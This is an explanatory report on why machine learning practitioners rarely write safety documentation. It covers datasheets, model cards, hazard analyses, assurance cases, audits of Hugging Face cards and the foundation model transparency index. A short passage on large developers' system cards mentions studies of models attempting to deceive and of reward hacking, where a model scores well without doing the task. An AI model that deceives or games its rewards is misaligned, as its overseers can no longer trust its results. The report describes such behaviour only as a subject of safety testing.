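# Why machine learning practitioners rarely adopt safety engineering documentation

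## What safety documentation is and who is asked to write it

Safety documentation consists of records written so that someone else can judge whether a system is acceptably safe. Engineers in aerospace, defence and the railways have produced it for decades, largely because regulators and customers ask for it. The practice reached machine learning late. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from patterns in example data rather than following rules somebody wrote. Practitioners are the people who build or evaluate such models at work, usually as data scientists or machine learning engineers. Most of them write little safety documentation, and even the short forms that researchers designed for them are often missing or contain little detail.

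A traffic sign classifier is a model that identifies the type of sign in a picture from a car's camera. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, found that speed limits of 20 were often misclassified as 70, and school crossings as cycle crossings. Misreading the speed limit could make a car accelerate to a dangerous speed, while confusing the crossings matters much less because both signs warn the driver to look out.

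A team could write three kinds of document about this classifier. A descriptive document contains facts about a dataset, model or system but no argument that it is safe. A hazard analysis record describes a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. An assurance case is an argument, based on evidence, that the system has a stated property.

### Datasheets and model cards

The two best-known descriptive documents date from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Real capacitors differ slightly from the ideal capacitor an engineer can assume on paper, and whether a difference matters depends on the circuit. Datasets are similarly components of models, and a flaw in the data can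 spread through a whole system.

A datasheet answers set questions about a dataset in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. For a collection of sign photographs, the composition questions would cover whether the pictures are a sample from a larger set, whether that sample is representative, and what errors it contains. Under uses, the creators would name tasks the data should not be used for, such as reading signs from a country it does not include. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and then to write the answers by hand. They rejected automation because writing the answers was supposed to make people reflect on their work and perhaps change it.

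They also tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the later version spreads them over the other stages. This is a small observation from the proposal's first year, but it suggests that the layout of a form affects what people are willing to put in it.

Model cards came a few months later, from a group mostly at Google. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. They had in mind cases such as commercial face recognition, whose makers had sold it without showing how badly it worked for darker-skinned women. Such errors came to light only once the models were in use and the people they affected complained. The main demand of a model card is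 therefore that developers break performance down by group and by condition, and do not stop at an average. It has nine sections, which the sign classifier could fill like this (the entries are invented):

| Section | What it asks for | Sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Neural network, version 3 |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users; uses out of scope | German signs seen by a forward camera; no other countries |
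| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may change performance | Light, rain, dirt, camera model |
| Metrics | Measures and thresholds, with reasons | Share of signs read correctly |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, with reasons for the choice | 10,000 photographs absent from training |
| Training data | The same, as far as the developer can disclose it | 40,000 photographs, nine in ten by day |
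| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | 99% by day, 91% at night |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms, mitigations | A misread limit could make a car speed |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No snow in the test photographs |

Similar forms soon followed these two. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including data statements for language datasets, "nutrition labels" for datasets, and FactSheets for whole AI systems. In *ABOUT ML*, Raji and Yang (2019) found that the templates ranged from one page to more than ten, and argued that documentation is as much a process as a document, because working through the questions prompts thought. Another related form is the system card, a longer report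 that an AI developer publishes about a released model or product, including its safety tests.

The two original proposals remain the reference point. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each has more than 2,000 citations, and a 2025 proposal, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, adds questions to the datasheet instead of creating a new format. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies not to admit a training dataset to their registry without a datasheet. However, citations and advice are poor evidence of what people do.

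### Hazard analyses

Two of the many hazard analysis methods in safety engineering come up repeatedly in work on machine learning. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) lists how each part or step of a system can fail and ranks the failures by score. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is used to look for unsafe control actions in a whole system, including its people.

Gao and colleagues applied FMEA to sign recognition. They multiplied the probability of each misreading by its severity to get a risk score. (FMEA normally includes the chance of detecting a failure in time as well, but they left this out because the classifier works on live images.) With invented scores from 1 to 5, two rows of such a worksheet might look like this:

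| Failure | Effect | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 20 read as 70 | Car accelerates far beyond the limit | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| School crossing read as cycle crossing | Warning still reaches the driver | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The rarer mistake ranks first. The accuracy figure on the model card counts each of these misreadings as one error, so a team that wanted only to raise that figure would do better to work on the crossings. The model card has room for a warning about speeding, under ethical considerations, but its format doesn't require a team to go through the possible misreadings one at a time.

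### Assurance cases

The most demanding kind of safety documentation is the assurance case. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which sets out a widely used way to diagram these cases, defines an assurance case as a convincing argument, with evidence behind it, that a system will work as intended when people use it for a specified purpose in specified surroundings. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is that the system is acceptably safe.

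*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) traces the spread of safety cases to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash. The companies involved had paid some attention to safety, and some standards existed, but they had failed to show that anyone had thought through the dangers systematically. European regulators, who until then had mostly written detailed rules and checked that companies followed them, began asking developers and operators to make the argument for safety themselves.

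An assurance case has a few standard parts. It begins with a claim, a statement that the author wants the reader to accept. A real one for a machine learning component appears in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system: the detector satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it within the conditions for which the designers built the system. Carried over to traffic signs, the top claim might be:

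> On German public roads, by day and in dry weather, the sign classifier meets the safety requirements that the car's designers allocated to it.

The roads, daylight and weather are context, the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold. Subclaims together support the claim. One might be that the classifier misreads a speed limit as a higher one no more than once in some very large number of signs, and another that the test photographs are good enough to establish this. An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as that the camera lens is clean. Evidence, such as test results, inspection reports and the FMEA worksheet, forms the bottom level of the argument.

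The subclaim about the photographs would need its own support. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) require that the model did not see the test data during development, that the data represents the conditions of use, and that its labels are correct. If someone had mislabelled a few hundred photographs, the accuracy figure would be unreliable, and so would every claim that depends on it. A datasheet would be an obvious place to check these points, which is one way the different kinds of document can work together.

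Assurance cases for machine learning do exist. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists several for parts of driving systems, including one for the component of Baidu's open-source Apollo software that predicts where other road users will go.

### Why a complete model card can describe an unsafe model

A model card can be good even when the model it describes is bad, so it should not be treated as a short safety case. One of the two worked examples in the original proposal is a card for a model that scores online comments for toxicity, with results for both an early and a later version. The early version performed poorly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The card for that version has every section it needs and reports the poor results plainly.

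Mitchell and colleagues meant a model card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. The decision about safety is therefore made outside the card, which need not contain the reasoning. They also wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity. Gebru and colleagues likewise ruled out treating a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

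The model card records that the sign classifier reads 91% of signs correctly at night. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the car drives at night, which signs make up the other 9%, and what else in the car would catch a mistake. A model card can be complete without any of this, but an author who wants to claim that the car is safe has to address all of it or limit the claim to daylight, as in the example above.

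Kelly argues that a safety case needs both evidence and an argument that explains it, so a finished FMEA worksheet still needs an argument to go with it. He was criticizing traditional safety engineering, where he had seen safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure tables and almost no explanation of how they related to safety.

None of this by itself makes an assurance case trustworthy. Kelly acknowledges that a company can have a document with "Safety Case" on the cover and still have no compelling argument. The Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing an argument in its notation does not make the argument true. The international standard for assurance cases specifies terms and structure but not the quality of the content, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022). An assurance case does, however, state a conclusion that a reviewer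 can challenge, either by denying that the subclaims establish the claim or by rejecting an assumption. A reviewer of a model card can dispute the facts or ask for more of them, but has no stated conclusion to challenge.

### The practitioner's work and the safety engineer's

A practitioner's daily work has little in common with producing an assurance case. Much of it takes place in notebooks, such as Jupyter notebooks, which mix code, results and text. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) describe notebooks as good scratch pads for testing ideas quickly, but with the well-known faults that they keep no proper version history and let people run pieces of code in any order. Nobody at a workshop described in *Assessing the Quality of Computational Notebooks for a Frictionless Transition* (2022) doubted that notebooks were important, but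 participants disagreed about how soon a project should replace them with standard code.

The work consists largely of experiments. Someone improving the sign classifier might add photographs taken at dusk, retrain the model, and check its score on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training. They keep the change if the score rises and drop it otherwise. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers who worked on applications from chatbots to autonomous vehicles. Constant experimenting produced many versions of a model, and only a small fraction reached users. Discarding most versions is part of the method, so Shankar, Garcia and colleagues thought it misguided to complain, as industry articles do, that 90% of models never get into production. A full set of safety documents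 for every version would therefore mostly describe models that nobody will use.

The same interviews are evidence that practitioners are not careless. Many of these engineers released changes in stages to a growing share of users, asked product managers and domain experts for their views at each stage, and kept several test datasets up to date, whereas textbooks describe evaluation with one fixed held-out dataset and one metric. They also took turns on call in case a model failed. They coordinated this work by talking, writing on Slack and filing tickets. Much of this is effectively safety work, but it probably does not leave a record that an outsider could use to judge the result.

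A safety engineer starts the documentation before there is anything to test. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the safety case begins at the concept stage with an assessment of what the system must do and what could go wrong. Engineers must be able to trace each safety requirement they derive to its source. The project issues reports at five or more points, including before user trials, production and entry into service, and people with the authority to refuse must approve them. The Ministry keeps the file for five years after disposing of the equipment, unless a law sets another period. Such procedures often have a safety standard behind them, a published set of requirements for developing systems whose failure could injure people. A company may have to meet the standard before it can sell its product.

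Responsibility for the sign classifier is split between these two occupations. The safety engineer is responsible for the car and has specialised software for writing assurance cases. But as Jöckel and colleagues point out, the data scientist is commonly responsible for the quality of the model inside the car. Data scientists work in Python and notebooks and seldom know the safety engineer's tools. Similarly, whoever made the dataset is expected to write the datasheet, and whoever released the model is expected to write the model card. In each case, the facts have to come from a practitioner, whose daily work is focused on the next experiment.

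There are four possible explanations for why so few practitioners write safety documentation. The first is incentives, since writing it takes the writer's time and mostly benefits other people. The second is culture, meaning what the field admires and rewards as good work. The third is tools, since the forms are separate from the notebooks where practitioners work. The fourth is that safety engineering methods were made for machines with identifiable parts and written specifications and fit learned models poorly, in which case practitioners may be right not to use them. All four could be true at once, but the effect of a legal requirement would depend on which matters most. It should produce useful documents if the main obstacle is incentives, but mostly useless paperwork if the main obstacle is poor fit.

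## What counts as adoption, and how much of it there is

Someone who says that practitioners have adopted model cards could mean several things. Teams might simply have a file with that name, or they might fill in every section, or keep the contents correct as the model changes. People outside the team might read the card. The card might also lead somebody to do something they would not otherwise have done. These amount to five levels of adoption, shown here for the sign classifier:

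| Level | The sign classifier's model card | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The file is there | A look at the repository |
| It is complete | All nine sections have content | A template to compare it with |
| It is accurate and current | The 91% at night is right, and belongs to the version now in the car | The model and the test photographs |
| Someone reads it | The safety engineer opens it before the car goes on sale | Access logs or interviews |
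| It changes a decision | She restricts the system to daylight | Some idea of what she would have done without it |

The levels are not strictly cumulative, since an engineer can act on a card that is only three lines long, or on one that is wrong. But safety documentation is meant to let someone else judge a system, and even a complete document can't do that if nobody reads it. Each level is also harder to check than the one before. Anyone can count files on a public website, while finding out whether a card changed a decision requires access to the people who made that decision. This is probably why almost all the evidence concerns existence and completeness.

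Most of it also comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs the largest public website for sharing models and datasets. Each model has a page with a text file called a README, which the site displays as the "model card". Datasets have similar pages with "dataset cards", for which Hugging Face suggests a template of five sections. Models that companies keep to themselves don't appear there, and neither does any documentation the companies write for them.

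### Whether a document exists

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) collected the cards of every model and dataset on Hugging Face in July 2022 and discarded the empty ones. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted model cards three months later, and *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) counted dataset cards the following spring. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) and *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) give more recent counts.

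| Date | Population | Share with a card | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 55,280 models | 39.6% (21,902) | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues |
| October 2022 | 74,970 models | 42.8% (32,111) | Liang and colleagues |
| March 2025 | All available models | Under 69% | *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* |
| 2025 | 1.86 million models | 67.0% (1,247,149) | Laufer and colleagues |
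| July 2022 | 6,758 datasets | 28.5% (1,925) | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues |
| March 2023 | 24,065 datasets | 30.9% (7,433) | Yang and colleagues |

Liang and colleagues report their share as 44.2%, but their counts give 42.8%. The measured adoption rate also depends on whether empty cards are included. Yang and colleagues found that 14,011 datasets had a card, but 6,578 of those cards were empty. Including the empty cards would have raised their figure from 31% to 58%.

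The share of models with a card thus rose from about two in five to two in three in under three years, although the counts are not strictly comparable. The shortest card Laufer and colleagues counted has 11 characters. Software writes some of the cards. Many models on Hugging Face are derivatives, made by training an existing model further or compressing it. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of the derivatives had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and that a derivative's card was on average half as long as the card of the model it was made from. Some of the rise since 2022 probably comes from training programs that produce a card along with the model, without any practitioner having adopted the practice.

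Nearly all popular models have a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found a card for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found one for 993 of 1,000 popular models. Even in October 2022, when most models had no card, those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. It is therefore more useful to ask what a popular model's card contains than whether it has one.

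### Whether it is complete

The length of model cards gives a first impression of adoption. The median card in Laufer and colleagues' data has 238 words, about half a page, whereas Mitchell and colleagues intended one or two pages. Cards for popular models tend to be longer, but only 231 of the 926 English cards among the 1,000 popular models that Toma and colleagues studied had at least 1,000 words of description.

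Bhat and colleagues read model cards more closely than most researchers. They studied 132 documents: 50 cards from popular Hugging Face models, 24 cards from GitHub (the main website for sharing code) whose authors chose to follow the model card proposal, 28 cards that companies published for commercial models, and, for comparison, 30 GitHub READMEs that did not mention model cards. They turned the proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document explains when to use the model. Several of them rated the same documents and revised the questions until they mostly agreed, and then one of them rated all 132.

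Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. The exceptions were the type of model, its date or version, its intended uses, and some description of its intended inputs. 32% of the documents named unsuitable uses for the model, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% included any measurements related to ethics or bias.

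A yes also required little detail. One card described its model as a Dutch version of BERT, a well-known language model, so a reader would know that it takes Dutch text but not whether that means news or social media posts. In its discussion of ethics, one company said only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. By contrast, Nvidia's card for a model that finds people and bags in pictures has details an engineer could use to decide where to put a camera. It gives the required image size and lists what the model may miss: objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects that are more than a fifth hidden, and anything in poor light.

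The sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because 52 of the 132 documents came from companies or from authors who had taken up the proposal voluntarily. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues got a similar result from a random sample of 378 cards on the same site. One card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations, one card had a section on caveats and recommendations, and 6.9% had a section on performance metrics. A heading for intended use appeared in 52.4% of the cards, but 31% of all cards had the heading with nothing under it.

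Liang and colleagues searched all 32,111 cards for keywords that indicate each section. Developers completed the training section most often, in 74.3% of cards, while 17.4% had a section on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Model-building tools, rather than developers, had apparently written 542 of the 639 environmental sections. Over time, the training section was becoming more common and most of the others less common.

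Dataset cards have the same imbalance. Hugging Face's template has a section called "Considerations for Using the Data", which covers social impact, biases and other limitations. Yang and colleagues found that this section made up 2.1% of the text in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 36.2% for the general description. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that only 9% of a sample of 321 dataset cards had any content in that section. Only 12% had information about who labelled the data, which a safety engineer would want to know before trusting the labels on test photographs.

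### Why the audits disagree

Audits from 2025 and 2026 produced figures that are hard to square with these. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they treated each topic in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. Chae and colleagues searched their 500 cards for safety-related words. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a program over 97,940 models that converts each page into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of what a model consists of and where it came from. Here is how often each group found something about ethics, limitations or safety:

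| Source | What counted | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | A section on ethical considerations | 378 model cards | 0.3% |
| Erfan and colleagues | A safety risk assessment that the program could extract | 97,940 models | 9.8% |
| Liang and colleagues | Keywords for a limitations section | 32,111 model cards | 17.4% |
| Bhat and colleagues | Any discussion of ethics or bias | 132 mixed documents | 35% |
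| Mamirov and colleagues | Bias and fairness at least mentioned | 100 model cards | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | Safety-related words | 500 most downloaded models | 75.2% |

Much of the spread comes from how strict each test was. A keyword search is very lenient. For 256 of their 500 models, Chae and colleagues found a word from the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It seems unlikely that half of all popular models come with a discussion of such weapons, so some of these matches are presumably accidental. They also complain that safety sections often contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone tested it.

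A search for set headings, by contrast, undercounts. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the cards they examined, including 97 for usage information alone, so a fixed list of headings will miss much of the relevant text. Automatic extraction can also fail completely. Erfan and colleagues got a rate of zero for both intended use and ethical considerations, which can't be right, because people who read the cards find that many cover intended use. They acknowledge that the program's limits may have affected which fields it filled in. Their check of the "description" field still shows that counting filled fields can mislead, since 99.99% of models had a description but only 211 of them (0.22%) had more than a placeholder.

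Some of the difference could be real improvement, because the two samples of Hugging Face cards that people read in full date from 2022. The methods are too different to tell how much. Mamirov and colleagues also found that the newer cards often treat bias and safety superficially.

The audits also seem to disagree about whether more popular models and datasets are better documented. Yang and colleagues found all five recommended sections in 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 47% of the top 100 model cards and 15.4% overall. But Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between the 100 most downloaded models and the next 270, and Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related words.

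These results can all be true. The comparisons that show a difference are between popular models and the whole site, much of which presumably consists of experiments that nobody meant others to use, while those that show none are between popular models and slightly less popular ones. Beyond a basic level of use, popularity doesn't seem to put much pressure on developers to write more. In the top 500, the amount of safety vocabulary depended more on a model's developer than on its popularity, with Meta and Google using more of it than Alibaba's Qwen team.

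For *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* (2025), Toma, Grewal and Bezemer collected 11,278 discussions in which people had asked questions about models on Hugging Face. They compared a sample of 419 questions with the standard model card template and judged that a card that followed it would have answered 178 (42.5%). This assumes that the developer would have filled in the right section in enough detail.

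Most of these 178 questions were about technical matters, such as how the developer had trained the model, what was in the training data and whether the licence allowed commercial use. None belonged in the sections on factors, ethical considerations or caveats. Developers therefore tend to leave out the sections that their users don't ask about. Those sections may still be useful, since the people a bad model would harm are unlikely to post questions on Hugging Face.

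### Accuracy, readers and decisions

These counts were made without checking the cards against the models. Bhat and colleagues had hoped to judge how well each document covered its subject, but their raters disagreed too much, so they recorded only whether the information was there. A card for the sign classifier that gave a wrong figure for night driving would have scored the same as a correct one.

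There is indirect evidence of problems with existing documentation. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, gathered 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face and noticed that many projects had identical passages on ethics. A copied warning may be true of the new model, particularly if that model was derived from the old one, but it is not evidence that anyone examined the new model. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely update the documentation after a major change to a model. That is plausible, and for the sign classifier it would mean that the card for version 3 is still up when version 4 is in the car. But grading the cards that exist at one moment does not measure how often this happens.

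Toma and colleagues did check for errors, but in cards written by a language model. They had it write cards for 48 well-documented models from the associated papers and files, and 54% of the cards were entirely correct. The others typically had one inaccurate section. They compared the generated cards with existing ones, which they assumed were accurate.

In the study of user questions, Toma and colleagues found that the answers to 22 of the questions were already available when users asked them. Some people evidently don't read the card, or can't find what they need in it. In some of these cases the answer was in the page's tags or on the parent model's card, where it would be easy to miss. The count can't be used to estimate how many users read the card, because anyone who found the answer there had no reason to post a question.

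A model card could change a decision by its reader, or by its writer, who might notice a problem while filling it in. Two experiments come close to testing this. Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 models to see whether downloads would rise, and Bhat and colleagues tested a notebook tool that prompts data scientists to write the missing sections. Neither group checked whether anyone restricted, repaired or withdrew a model in use because of something in its card.

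### The largest developers

Researchers score the biggest AI companies by name, using information from beyond Hugging Face. The best-known exercise is an annual index for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering the data and computing power used to build a model, its risks and safety tests, and its use after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025 (the paper's summary gives 40). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

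The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025, and they made several of them harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that scored lowest. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but six did not in 2025, so the researchers compiled those companies' public information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Much of the earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, also came from a change in method, which allowed companies to disclose new information in their submissions.

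Some of the fall is probably real. Six companies from the 2024 edition lost points: Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. OpenAI and Meta both submitted their own reports in 2025, so a change in who gathered the information doesn't explain their lower scores, although the new indicators might. The clearest evidence is that AI21 Labs disclosed its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but didn't disclose the same information in 2025.

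The index is a rough measure of safety documentation. It gives points for a company's organization chart and its water use, neither of which helps anyone decide whether a model is safe. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of their risk tests but seldom explain the tests well enough for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. Jöckel and colleagues would require a data scientist to settle this question before an assurance case could rely on the test results.

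The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, but its models were already ageing when it came out. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) lists them, and they include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Mamirov and colleagues, writing the same month, reviewed the documentation of the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

Mamirov and colleagues also had language models score the public documentation of 50 models, and xAI was among the best companies, at about 80%. The index gave the same company 14 out of 100. The two groups may have looked at different models, and the automatic scorers may have been generous. But the scores also depend on what information each ranking counts. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the *Atlas* score, while the index has long sections on training data, computing power and patterns of use,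 where companies disclose least.

### Two hard cases

The first difficult case in defining adoption is a README that a website labels "model card". Hugging Face gives every model's README this label without checking its content or structure at publication, so a count of model cards on the site is a count of READMEs. Bhat and colleagues found that the Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards. GitHub READMEs whose authors had chosen the term themselves were more likely to include evaluation results and unsuitable uses. The author's decision to write a model card seems to be what matters, and the label alone does not show that anyone made that decision.

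A README with only installation commands should count as a missing model card, because it has none of the content that defines one. Who wrote the card also matters. Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the 50 cards in the sample on behalf of the models' creators. Users may not care who wrote a card if it is good, but when the question is why practitioners don't write documentation, a card written by an outsider or a program is a case of a practitioner not writing one.

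A long system card from a large developer raises the opposite problem. It clearly exists, and it may be very thorough. In their review of five developers, Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covers test attacks by several outside organizations, biological risks and attempts by the model to deceive. They also found that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 includes investigations of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. They point out that documentation on this scale requires dedicated teams and has to combine the work of engineers, safety researchers and communications staff.

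Such a document shows that the company has adopted safety documentation. The staff who run the safety tests and write up the results have adopted it too, and they count as practitioners because they evaluate models for a living. But the engineers who trained the model may have contributed little more than answers to questions, and the card is almost no evidence of what they would write if nobody had the job of asking them. It is even weaker evidence of what a data scientist would write at a company with no such staff. While outsiders can't repeat the tests, the card's length also doesn't prove that it is accurate.

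### Hazard analyses and assurance cases

All of these figures are for descriptive documents. None of the audits covers FMEA, STPA or assurance cases, so this section has no percentage for those methods to compare with the 67% for model cards. Erfan and colleagues found a field for safety risk assessment in 9.8% of models, but that figure does not measure use of these methods, because a developer can mention a risk without having searched for hazards systematically.

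Counting hazard analyses and safety cases would also take a different method. The model card and dataset card templates have no section for a hazard analysis, and a manufacturer normally writes a safety case for a regulator or a customer, not for a public website. A low count on Hugging Face would therefore be weak evidence that few teams write them. Researchers have published individual assurance cases, such as the one for the SMIRK pedestrian detector, which show that a team can write one for a machine learning component, but not how many teams do.

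## The incentive explanation: the writer pays and others benefit

The incentive explanation treats a missing model card as a sensible decision by the person who would have had to write it. It rests on four premises:

1. Writing safety documentation takes up the practitioner's time.
2. Most of the benefit goes to people who use the model or dataset later.
3. Performance reviews, promotions and publications reward launches and results, and documentation counts for little in any of them.
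4. Nobody outside the team, such as a customer or a regulator, insists on having the document.

If all four are true, practitioners will write less documentation than would be best for everyone involved, even if they are competent and agree that it is useful.

A model card could benefit its users far more than its author. Suppose it takes her 6 hours to write, later saves her 1 hour because she can look up a detail instead of working it out again, and saves 40 users an hour each.

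| | Hours spent | Hours saved | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| 40 users | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Everyone | 6 | 41 | +35 |

The card is worth writing if more than five people use it, but the author loses five hours whether it has 40 users or 40,000. She would benefit from writing it only if somebody gave her money, credit or help worth more than five hours, or if the card took less than an hour to write. If half an hour of notes saved her as much time as a full card, she might write only those, which would explain why many cards contain little.

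### What practitioners told interviewers

*Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) provides the most direct evidence. Chang and Custis worked at the Partnership on AI, the organization behind *ABOUT ML*, and interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Fourteen were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the rest were executives, product managers, ethics or policy staff, and a technical writer. Twelve worked at AI platform companies, eight at large technology corporations, and four at consulting firms.

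Chang and Custis interviewed only people who already worked on documentation in some way, so the interviewees were probably keener on it than most practitioners. Some of what they said was also second-hand, from people whose job was to persuade reluctant colleagues.

Interviewees said companies struggled to see a return on documentation. Companies put other work first unless a regulation or business requirement forced them to document. One start-up founder called documentation a "luxury" compared with building products. A start-up's chief technology officer couldn't justify hiring a risk manager because the board would rather have another data scientist or more features.

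Individual practitioners had little to gain from writing documentation. The person leading documentation at a large company said that practitioners got "very little benefit" from model cards and saw no reason to write down what they already knew. Some engineers saw documentation as non-technical work that did not affect their performance evaluations or promotions, and preferred to spend the time on technical projects. Managers and clients often set aside no time for it.

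Some companies changed the incentives by requiring documents before a launch review or by including them in the project plan. One engineer whose team assigned documentation as a task said that finishing his tickets was a reward in itself, so the incentive may not need to be large.

Smaller organizations have the same problem and less money. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups. Teams shared what they learned about their data and models through informal discussions, or what one interviewee called "water cooler talk". Only one interviewee, from a city's analytics office, described a deliberate effort to write this knowledge down, and Hopkins and Booth guess that this was because the office was a public body. One start-up thought it was "too early" to invest in tracking versions of its models and data. Another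 could afford this only because it had won free credit from Google's cloud service.

Investors probably strengthen the bias towards results, since teams often used a model's accuracy to satisfy them. A start-up that may not exist next year also has less reason to care about the hours a document would save then.

In companies with several teams, one team often has to write the documentation while another benefits from it. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reported interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organizations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. Teams that built models almost never got enough documentation to understand the data that other teams gave them. One interviewee worked with a source that could have 10,000 features, or columns of data, and other teams kept adding more. Another couldn't get help from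 the team that ran the company's data warehouse, because the project's effect on profits was hard to measure. Because documentation was missing, one organization lost knowledge, and even a model, when people left.

Responsibilities were also often unclear. Many model teams thought their job ended when they delivered a model with a tested accuracy, while several product teams had no plan for testing the whole system. With the sign classifier, the model team would report 91% at night, and nobody would be responsible for checking whether that was good enough for the car. Model teams rarely received requirements about anything except accuracy and data security, and only two interviewees had received any about fairness. A practitioner whose colleagues ask only about accuracy has little reason to write about anything else.

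One finding doesn't fit the incentive explanation as well. Some model teams hired an outside company to collect or label data. These teams had the power to set terms and suffered the consequences if the labels were wrong, yet they also often explained what they wanted verbally and wrote little of it down. Writing it down would have mainly benefited the teams themselves, so something else must have stopped them, perhaps habit or not knowing what to specify.

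*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners. It lists a lack of organizational incentives, resources and education among the common problems. It describes these as obstacles to system-wide qualities in general, so it only indirectly supports the incentive explanation for missing documents.

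All of these interviews took place before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Most of the newer evidence on incentives comes from measuring documents and downloads.

### What a card costs to write

Six hours may be far too high an estimate for a basic card. For an experiment on downloads, Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for other people's models, and each took 40 minutes on average. If her card took that long, the author in the example would herself save more time than she spent writing it.

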